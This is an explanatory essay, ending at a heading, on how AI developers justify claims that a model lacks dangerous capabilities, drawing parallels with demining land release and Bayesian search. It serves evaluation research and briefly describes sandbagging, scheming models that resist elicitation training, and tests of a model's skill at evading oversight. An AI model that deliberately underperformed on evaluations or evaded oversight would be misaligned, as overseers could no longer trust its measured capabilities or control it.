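# How to justify a claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

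## What it means to say that a capability is absent

A dangerous capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that could contribute to severe harm, for example by substantially helping with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Developers test their most advanced models for such abilities before release and sometimes justify a release by arguing that the model lacks them. This argument relies on a search that found nothing. Deminers, who clear land of mines and other explosives after a war, rely on the same kind of search when they tell a farmer that a field is safe. The United Nations has published standards for demining since 1997.

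A developer claims that a dangerous capability is absent when it places its model below a capability threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy with such thresholds, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as levels that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed in May 2026, lists dangerous capabilities that cover cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. Some of these capabilities already exist. The same document cites a finding that leading language models surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols.

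### Inability, propensity and safeguards

Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. This could mean that the model cannot give useful help; that it could but, as trained, tends not to; or that filters and monitoring around the model would stop a user from getting that help. Each claim needs different evidence.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, use the term "inability argument" for the case that a system is too weak to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. Such an argument concerns the system's capability, not its propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes these as what a system can do and what it tends to do. The two are easy to confuse in a test result. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills and a low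 tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. An evaluator who saw only the low persuasion score could mistake it for a lack of skill. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that proof that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it.

Safeguards are often separate from the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A filter that blocks harmful requests is part of the system. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can run the model without the filter, and a claim that relied on the filter no longer holds. A true claim that the model itself lacks the capability would still hold after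 publication, at least until somebody modified the model.

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a refusal on a test looks much like a failure, so a model that refuses may seem to lack a capability it has. Some evaluators therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusal training.

In 2025, several companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. These companies could no longer claim that their models lacked the capability, so the case for release had to rest on the safeguards.

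### How strong is "cannot"?

Even with propensity and safeguards set aside, "the model cannot do it" is ambiguous. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on the philosophy of human abilities to clarify it. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he may get the vases wrong, but he still has the ability, so failure on one occasion does not entail a lack of competence. Language models are much more sensitive to their circumstances than Kevin is, and changing the prompt can turn failure into success.

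Harding and Sharadin suggest that people who work on machine learning mostly operate with the following definition:

*A model can do X if and only if there is some set of conditions under which it reliably does X.*

The conditions include the prompt, the method of drawing answers from the model and the software around it. Harding and Sharadin think the definition too generous, because a model might reliably give right answers by coincidence, for instance by having memorised them. For a claim of absence that is an error on the cautious side. The trouble comes with the negation:

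*A model cannot do X if and only if there is no set of conditions under which it reliably does X.*

One set of conditions with reliable success settles the matter in favour of "can". Failure under a hundred sets of conditions leaves the hundred-and-first open. So it matters a good deal which of these a developer is asserting:

- The model does not do it when a user asks plainly.
- The model does not do it after a stated amount of elicitation, meaning effort spent on getting its best performance by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training.
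- The model would not do it after any effort whatever.

Test results support claims only about the conditions tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a practice network that the model has to break into) that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range until the evaluators allowed it at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes. If an evaluator had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, every model would have failed. The evaluator could have correctly reported that no model completes this range within 10 million tokens, with these tools, and that report would still be correct today. A report that no model can complete the range would have been false when written, but nothing in the evaluator's results could have shown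 that.

Stopping at 100 million tokens would leave the evaluator with the same problem, because somebody else could use a billion. AISI mentions a software test by the research group Epoch in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

Evaluators can raise the token budget in steps and track how the score changes. If the score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, which is evidence that more tokens would not have helped. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau on two ranges that simulate attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system, with gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*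 (2026) notes that a plateau can mean either that extra computation does not help or that the test protocol imposed the limit. In the second case, a better tool might raise the score further.

Taken literally, "any effort whatever" includes training the model to do what it could not do before, and hardly any model would pass that test. A more sensible claim is that the capability is not even latent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws a similar line within training, between making already accessible behaviour more reliable and extending what the model can reach. Tests still cannot establish that a capability is not latent, because a different method might have worked where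 the ones tried failed. An attacker also has no reason to care whether training revealed a capability or created it.

Tests can therefore support the claim that a model lacks a capability under plain requests or under a stated elicitation method, within the limits of statistical error, but not the claim that no possible effort would elicit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges that no test available today is good enough to exclude a particular harmful ability. This judgement seems best read as ruling out the claim about all possible effort while leaving the more limited claims open.

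### Capability comes in degrees

Capabilities come in degrees. A model may complete the early steps of a long attack but not the later ones, complete the whole attack only once in fifty attempts, or complete it only with a lot of resources. AISI tracks three such dimensions, which it calls reach (the hardest task a model can solve), reliability and efficiency.

It also combines reach and reliability into a single figure, the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which the model has an 80% chance of success. For one recent model on narrow cyber tasks, the horizon was around 40 minutes when the model could use 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours when it could use 50 million. Because the horizon is a matter of degree, somebody has to decide what length of task, at what success rate and with how many tokens, would count as dangerous. A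 capability is "absent" if the model falls below that level.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* contains a formal version of this idea. Write *m*(*M*; *q*, *p*) for the score of model *M* on a question *q* under a prompt *p*. The capability counts as present when the average score over a range of questions and prompts,

E[*m*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] ≥ τ,

stays significantly above a baseline τ and small rewordings do not upset it. The threshold is there in the definition. For dangerous capabilities, though, the average over prompts is the wrong quantity. If one prompt in a hundred gets a working attack out of the model, the average is low and the capability counts as absent, while an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time. Harding and Sharadin allow for this when they remark that the reliability worth demanding depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones a single situation in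 which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

An evaluator can therefore go wrong in a way that a deminer can't. Both can be mistaken about a fact, whether that is if a field is clear or how capable a model is. But the evaluator can also set the threshold too high, so that a model well below it still does harm. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues ask a developer to justify the threshold as well as the measurement.

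### How deminers release land

Land release is the process of declaring land safe when it has been suspected of containing explosive ordnance. The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) issues the international standards, which cover mines, cluster munitions, unexploded shells, booby traps and other explosive ordnance. In each affected country, a national authority adapts these standards and sets the local rules.

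The process starts by sorting land according to evidence. UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009, last amended in 2019) defines a suspected hazardous area as one with only indirect evidence of contamination, such as good farmland that nobody uses or the recollections of former soldiers. A confirmed hazardous area has direct evidence, such as visible parts of a mine, a crater, or an accident at a known spot. Even if people have avoided a field for years because they believe it is mined, the standard requires other evidence before anyone records the field as hazardous.

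Three activities can then remove land from the list of areas that may be contaminated. Non-technical survey gathers records, testimony and signs of land use without searching the ground with instruments. If it finds no evidence of contamination, the land is "cancelled". Technical survey uses instruments, dogs or machines to search all or part of the area, and land where it finds no evidence of contamination is "reduced". Clearance removes or destroys the explosives in a specified area, which makes the land "cleared". Teams usually take the cheaper steps first, though the order is not fixed. UNMAS requires the same level of confidence for all three, so cancelled land, which nobody has searched with instruments, is supposed to be as safe as cleared land.

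The last step in mine clearance is handing the land back to its owners. In Lebanon, for example, the national mine action centre's standard, *Clearance Requirements* (LMAC, 2023), provides for an inspection of the cleared land before the formal handover.

The owner's certificate covers less than the word "cleared" suggests. It applies only to specified hazards, and UNMAS allows land to be released from suspicion of mines while other explosive remnants of war are still suspected. It also applies only to a specified depth, so a shell below that depth does not make the certificate false. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, defines the specified depth as the one that the parties have contracted or agreed, as determined by the national authority.

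Depth is not always the right limit for clearance; for example, it means little in a bombed apartment block. Since 2018, the definition of clearance in UNMAS's *Glossary of mine action terms, definitions and abbreviations* (2003) has also allowed "other agreed parameters". GICHD advises planners to base these parameters on evidence of how people will use the place afterwards.

### Stating the limits of an AI claim

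A claim that a model lacks a capability should specify the capability, its threshold, and the amount of elicitation, just as a claim that a field is safe should specify the hazard and the depth searched. "The model has no dangerous cyber capability" is too vague because it leaves out these limits. A usable claim would be closer to "the named version of the model, with these tools and no further training, did not complete an attack of this length in this many attempts of up to 50 million tokens each." This sounds weaker, but a reader can check it and see what it doesn't cover.

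The advice to set limits by later use also applies to AI models. A field that will carry a building's foundations needs a deeper search than one for grazing sheep, and a model open to the public needs a harder test than one limited to a few vetted customers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar policy from one developer, under which testers equip the model with the tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act) that "a particular threat actor might seek to leverage".

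The comparison is weaker on how long a result stays valid. After handover, the agreed search depth remains adequate for as long as people use the land as planned. With a model, users can do more over time because new scaffolding appears and, as AISI points out, the cost per token falls, so a token budget that only a wealthy organisation could once afford may come within an ordinary criminal's means. Buhl and colleagues sketch a claim for an imaginary model that includes a margin for such improvements. The developer allows in advance for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and for additional training with over 10% of the computation used in the model's initial training. Once the improvements exceed that allowance, the claim lapses and the developer has to make the case again.

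## How an inability argument is built

A test score does not show by itself that a model is safe to release. Someone also has to explain why failing a set of computer puzzles means the model would not help a criminal break into a power company. A developer can do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates safety cases to 1965, when Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry. Aircraft and car makers now use them too.

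### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each one for an imaginary model:

- Objectives are the requirements that the developer must meet. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
- Scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds. Anyone with a free account can use the imaginary model, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff.
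- Evidence includes test reports, the findings of outside testers, and a record of how experts chose the capability limits.
- Arguments explain why the evidence shows that the developer has met the objectives.

The reader should presume that the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise.

In demining, the national standard states what survey and clearance must achieve before land counts as released, so a demining team does not have to invent its own argument. AI developers have no equivalent standard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers must therefore work out for themselves how much assurance is enough.

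### Where inability arguments came from

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments for an AI system's safety into four categories. They explained them by asking why a robber might fail to steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet.
- Control: the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail.
- Trustworthiness: the robber is free and able to steal it, but is firmly committed to obeying the law.
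- Deference: the owner takes a security manager's word that the diamond is safe. For AI, the manager would be another AI system that has earned trust as an adviser.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models improved. They thought an inability argument could give strong assurance about a weak model but would fail for one that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy, because such a model would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 could no longer rely on an inability argument for biological harm.

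A standard inability argument starts with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team lists ways to cause harm with the model and designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for the harmful activity. If the concern is a terrorist building a biological weapon, the proxy might be a set of questions about weapon development, with a pass mark of 50%. The developer then shows that the model fails the proxy tasks even after training on them, and argues that this training would have revealed the ability if the model had it. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable while in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm.

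### The cyber template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) turned this outline into a detailed diagram for one kind of harm, cyberattacks. They chose cyber because researchers understood the ways of causing harm there relatively well.

The diagram consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Most of the arguments use either decomposition, which breaks a claim into parts, or substitution, which replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. Decomposition depends on a side-claim that the parts cover the whole, and substitution depends on a side-claim that the new claim adequately represents the original. These side-claims require most of the judgement, since a model's test score cannot establish them.

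The top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans and colleagues do not define "unacceptable" numerically, because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk threshold. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* does try to quantify risk, and offers nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks as a first attempt.

Below the top claim, the diagram splits into conventional attacks, which use methods already seen, and novel ones. A developer can list the conventional attacks and test for them. Nobody knows what to test for with novel attacks, so the developer commits to watching for them, revising the safety case if one appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency. The novel-attack half of the template is closer to a control argument than an inability argument. It also fails for a model with published weights,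 because the developer cannot take it offline.

### One branch, from attacker to test score

Goemans and colleagues fully develop one branch on the conventional side. The attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The harm is that this person finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply.

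The branch begins with this claim:

*The model would not uplift any attacker who uses conventional methods, even without safeguards.*

To uplift an attacker is to raise them to the level of a more skilled tier. The tier above the technical non-expert is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer breaks the claim down into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One of the resulting claims is:

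*The model would not uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.*

The inference depends on the list of risk models covering everything that matters. Developers need to test only the "easiest" risk models, because an AI model too weak for these is unlikely to help with anything harder.

Nobody can test this claim on a real power grid, so the developer replaces it with one about proxy tasks:

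*The model stays below the threshold on two sets of exercises, one in finding weaknesses and one in exploiting them.*

The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must obtain a string of characters hidden in a target system. The assumption is that a model that fails them could not help the attacker in reality. This holds only if both the tasks and the threshold are right. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. Experiments with volunteers can supply those baselines, though a volunteer may be less determined than a criminal.

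Next, the developer chooses how to run the exercises. The model can work alone in automated tests, work with a person who gives hints and adjusts its tools, or help volunteers attempt the tasks. Tests with volunteers show most directly how much a beginner gains from the model. Automated tests still matter, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent on top of the model that does better than the attacker could by chatting with the model. In this step, the developer assumes that the chosen methods cover the ways a real attacker would use the model.

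At the bottom is a claim that evaluators can check against their records:

*In automated tests with human oversight, the model did not score higher than the cybersecurity apprentice baseline.*

For this result to be evidence of what the model can do, the evaluators must have drawn out its full ability. The template assumes that they could fail to do so for only two reasons. They might put in too little effort, which Goemans and colleagues call "prosaic underelicitation", or the model might deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging.

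The wording of the bottom claim leaves a small gap. A model that exactly matches the apprentice baseline passes because it has not scored "higher", even though a model that brought a non-expert up to apprentice level would have provided uplift.

### How the argument can fail when every score is correct

Suppose that the evaluators made no errors and the model really did score below the baseline. The top claim can still be false.

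The developer may have left out a risk model. Goemans and colleagues note that governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer who works from public sources will not know about them. Their definition of uplift also omits increases in the scale of attacks. If a skilled criminal uses the model to attack a hundred companies instead of one, this does not count as uplift under the template, because the criminal has not moved up a tier. They acknowledge that a better framework would count the scale and frequency of attacks. It would also count attacks that an AI system carries out by itself, which they still considered speculative in 2024.

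Testing only the easiest risk models also weakens the argument. A model's advice might contain too many mistakes for a technical non-expert to use but still save an expert a week of work. This model would pass the test for the technical non-expert, and the developer would wrongly infer that it can't help anyone more skilled. Deminers avoid this error by naming the hazard on the certificate, whereas the template's top claim covers all cyber risk.

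A proxy task supports a claim of inability only if every real attack requires at least as much skill as the proxy does. If the proxy tasks are harder than real attacks, a model can fail all of them and still be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues' tasks for finding weaknesses range from spotting a known flaw from a short description to discovering complex new ones. A low average across that range could hide a good score on the easy tasks, and those skills may be all that an attacker needs.

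A proxy can also differ in kind from the real activity. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator picks the target, whereas a criminal can try thousands of organisations and needs only one with poor defences. Evaluators may also be under commercial pressure to choose tasks the model does badly on.

To show that a proxy is valid, a developer can ask experts how well each kind of attacker would do on it, or measure this in an experiment. Goemans and colleagues also suggest checking whether people can use the test results to predict how the model will do under untested conditions. This check seems the most informative of the three because the predictions can turn out wrong.

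Finally, evaluators may test the model in a weaker setup than a real attacker would use. An evaluator who only chats with the model will miss what it can do as part of an agent. Goemans and colleagues match the elicitation effort to the attacker in the risk model, so a test for risks from beginners needs less elicitation than one for risks from governments. Even the best public methods may not be enough for governments, because a state could train the model on a private database of vulnerabilities.

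### How a safety case records doubts

In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a recorded reason to doubt part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence for the claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim. Missing risk models, poor proxies and weak settings mostly lead to undercutting defeaters, so more careful scoring does not remove them.

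Barrett and colleagues applied the Assurance 2.0 method to the cyber template. Under this method, the developer investigates every defeater. The claim stands if the doubt proves unfounded; otherwise the developer has to change the argument or the system. A minor doubt may remain as a residual risk if somebody assesses and explicitly accepts it. Until the developer has dealt with a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported.

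Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters, or doubts about the argument. The table gives their suggested answers and Barrett and colleagues' estimates of how likely each doubt is to be correct.

| Doubt | Suggested answer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from novel attacks may outpace monitoring | None worked out | 71% |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down | None worked out | 67% |
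| Some methods of attack are secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities | 69% |
| Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly on | Outside validation of the tasks, or a task standard | 66% |
| Combined scores may miss real abilities | Outside validation of the tasks, or a task standard | 68% |
| Attackers may keep their improvements to a model secret | Set the capability threshold cautiously | 62% |
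| Attackers may have better training data | Set the capability threshold cautiously | 73% |
| A scheming model may resist the training meant to reveal its abilities | Watch for sudden jumps in capability between models | 19% |

Barrett and colleagues produced the estimates by giving 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the roles of different experts and letting them revise their answers over up to five rounds. The estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the procedure. But copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The estimates are more useful for illustrating how a developer might decide which doubts to investigate first.

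### Stating confidence in the whole argument

The claims in the template are either true or false, with nothing in between. Goemans and colleagues suggested that later work attach probabilities to them, and Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of the novel-attack branch. There, a developer claims that it could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The claim depends on seven components, counting the side-claims. If all seven are necessary and independent of one another, the probability that the claim holds is their product:

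P(claim) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇

If a claim depends on seven components and the developer is 95% confident in each, confidence in the claim is only about 70%. To reach 95% overall, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. A more cautious method, which adds the probabilities that each component is wrong instead of multiplying the probabilities that each is right, gives almost the same requirement. A full safety case has many more than seven components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in claims about future events, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model.

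A developer who spells out an extra assumption adds another factor below one to the calculation, so a more thorough case gets a lower score than a careless one. The components are also not really independent, since several of them may depend on the same team and budget. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of 19 safety practitioners interviewed had a negative view of numerical confidence methods. They conclude that the numbers are better for comparing arguments and finding weak points than for deciding whether to release a model.

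A developer can also express confidence without a formula. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* advises having less confidence as test results approach the threshold, because small errors in the proxy or the threshold then matter more. Clymer and colleagues earlier proposed a "margin of safety", which a developer demonstrates by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the task. Such a margin addresses several doubts at once, but it doesn't help with a risk model that nobody thought of.

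### What critics have said since

Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept, meant to show that such a safety case could be viable in principle. They say that it does not guarantee safety and that some of its claims could be false. They suggest that the core challenge may be completeness, since a developer can never be sure it has found every relevant risk model. AISI, whose researchers helped write the template, adds that a full case would also need evidence about the developer's safety culture and staff training.

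Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law, object that for novel attacks the template goes from evidence to the claim that there is no risk without an argument in between. Barrett and colleagues had already sketched a hypothetical argument to fill this gap. It relies on the seven-day shutdown and on the claim that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of detection. Writing the argument out makes it easy to see that the second claim is the weak point, since past attacks may be a poor guide to attacks that use AI.

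Feakins and colleagues also object more broadly that AI safety cases mostly start when the model is finished and report that the developer found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". This is a fair criticism of a safety case that contains only an inability argument, but it is less damaging to the inability argument itself. Even if a developer showed that it had removed weapons-related material from the training data, somebody would still have to test whether the model lacked the capability as a result.

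Ready-made templates can also make it harder to distinguish inability from refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two examples of what it calls an "intrinsic argument". The first is that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it. The second is that a system's training makes it refuse harmful requests in the scenarios tested, which is a claim about propensity.

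The most detailed public test of an inability argument concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) present 16 tests and argue that a model that fails them is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. One premise of their argument is that a scheming model would need both great skill at avoiding oversight and an understanding of its own situation. This premise serves the same purpose as the list of risk models in the cyber template.

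Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for flaws in this argument. They challenged the premise with historical cases in which ordinary oversight failed without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes because of bad code, although this is below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm. These cases cast doubt on DeepMind's supporting claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, but because both were accidents, they do not prove that a scheming model could cause such harm without stealth.

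The reviewers also graded the test results as moderate support for the claim that the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacks the abilities as measured by these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its example, the RobotCorp case, includes a similar inability argument about scheming, but it also examines each route to harm separately and adds controls, so the whole case does not depend on the disputed premise.

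Other critics doubt the value of safety cases themselves. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because writing a safety case harms people's reasoning. Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer who sets out to show that its own model is safe will tend to find reasons to think so. They propose appointing opponents inside and outside the company to find flaws.

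Clymer and colleagues wanted outside experts to write a "risk case" against each model. Feakins and colleagues replied that Britain's Ministry of Defence had reviewed and rejected this idea. The reviewers of the DeepMind argument nevertheless wrote three similar "counter-cases". In one, they argued that the tests could not support the conclusion drawn from them.

They also criticised the DeepMind argument for omitting the conditions under which it would stop applying. Developers work to improve some of the abilities that a model must lack for an inability argument to hold, because an AI system that understands its situation is a more useful product. The reviewers therefore want each case to include how long it is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Clymer and colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2024, in which approval would last for a fixed period and auditors would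 monitor the system and could withdraw approval early.

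## What a clean test result is worth

An inability argument rests on a record of tasks that a model attempted and failed. How much that record should lower our belief that the model has the capability depends on how likely the capability was before the test and how likely the test was to reveal it if it existed. Bayes' rule combines these two probabilities, as it does in searches for mines or a lost aircraft.

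### Bayes' rule for a failed search

Suppose 1,000 fields are suspected of containing mines and 100 of them do. Each field then has a prior probability (the probability before the search) of 10%. A team searches every field with a detection probability of 90%, which is the chance of finding mines in a field that has them. It finds mines in 90 fields and misses them in 10. If the team never raises a false alarm, it declares 910 fields clean, and 10 of those contain mines. A field declared clean therefore still has a 1.1% chance of containing mines.

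Bayes' rule gives the answer for any prior probability π and detection probability *d*:

P(present | nothing found) = π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)]

With a detection probability of 50%, the team misses 50 of the fields with mines. A total of 950 fields come back clean, and the chance that one of them has mines is 5.3%.

The prior matters as much as the search. If half the fields contained mines, a clean result from the better search would still leave a 9.1% chance that a field was mined. An unsearched field with a 1% prior is slightly safer than a field with a 10% prior that has passed the better search. UNMAS can therefore ask for the same confidence in cancelled land as in cleared land, provided that the records and testimony behind the low prior are good.

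The rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that the thing is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The clean search multiplies these odds by 1 − *d*, or 0.1, which gives 1 to 90. This multiplier is called a likelihood ratio, and it is the probability of the result if the thing is present divided by the probability of the same result if the thing is absent.

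If the team never raises a false alarm, it reports every empty field as clean, so the denominator of that ratio is 1. If it raised a false alarm in 20% of empty fields, the ratio would be 0.1/0.8, and a field reported clean would have a 1.4% chance of containing mines.

For an AI model, *d* is the chance that the evaluators would have seen dangerous performance from a model capable of it. Evaluators seldom know this number. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how testing could track dangerous capabilities over time, but says it is hard to infer the detection probability of real evaluations from their published results. Measuring *d* requires trials on models known to have the capability.

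### A second search

A second team now searches the 910 fields where the first team found no mines, again with a detection probability of 90%. If its misses are independent of the first team's, it finds mines in nine of the ten fields that still have them. That leaves one mined field in 901, or 0.11%.

But the first team may have missed those ten fields because the mines have plastic cases and the team used metal detectors. A second team with the same detectors will miss them too, and the chance of mines stays at 1.1%. For a case between these extremes, suppose that five of the original 100 fields have mines that no metal detector can find, and that each search catches about 95% of the rest. One search still detects mines in about 90% of the 100 fields. After two searches, the chance of mines is 0.58%, and more searches can't bring it below 0.55%.

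Shared failure of this kind delayed the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. The aircraft had two underwater beacons, one on each flight recorder. Ships listened for them for 31 days along the intended flight path and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) later estimated how strongly this silence suggested that the wreckage was elsewhere. They put the chance that a beacon survived a crash at 80% and the chance that the sensors would pick up a working beacon within range at 90%. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one within range was 92%. If they always survived or failed together, it was 72%. The analysts gave the second case three times the weight of the first and arrived at 77%.

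The wreck lay in the area that the ships had covered. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a charged battery, it produced no signal, and Stone and colleagues concluded that both beacons had probably failed. They had already doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed neither had worked, and the wreck was in a high-probability area of that map. The 2011 search found it within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) observes that searchers who had treated the covered area as clear would not have found it.

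Stone and colleagues handled an earlier failure more cautiously. Aircraft had searched for almost six days before they found any floating debris, which seemed unlikely if the search had worked as assumed. The analysts therefore assigned a 70% probability that this search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. An evaluator can make the same allowance. If there is a 20% chance that a test with a nominal detection probability of 90% did not work at all, its real detection probability is 72%. A clean result then lowers a 10% prior probability that the model has the capability to 3.0%, instead of 1.1%. Two AI evaluators who use the same prompts and agent software could both miss a capability for the same reason, like the two teams with metal detectors.

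### The rule of three

A model may succeed at a task only once in 500 attempts, so when evaluators see no successes, it makes sense to ask how high its success rate could still be.

If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

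(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it widely known in a 1983 medical article, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell their main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). A dye that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors tried a new dye on 167 patients and none reacted. The upper bound on the new dye's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old dye's risk. To show that the new dye was no worse, the doctors would have needed about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

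Drug regulators still require the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask, before applying the rule, how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects, since a trial will record no headaches if investigators never asked patients about them.

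Whether a bound is low enough depends on the tolerance someone chooses. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, tested for false alarms on 20 components where there was nothing to find, and recorded none. The exact upper bound on its false-alarm rate is therefore 13.9%. The protocol passed because its tolerance, set beforehand, was 20%. With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would have failed.

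A 95% bound means that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. A probability for the rate itself requires a prior here too. Winkler and colleagues show that someone who expected the new dye to resemble the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, should be 95% sure after the trial that the risk is below 0.11%, a sixteenth of the figure from the rule of three. An evaluator with good reason to think a model is weak can justify a stronger conclusion in the same way, but the extra strength comes entirely from that reason.

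These bounds are also awkward to use in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that their pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several of them. A cautious bound on one quantity can also make the final risk estimate too low. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound for the test's false-alarm rate gives her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gives about 5%.

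### How many clean prompts are enough

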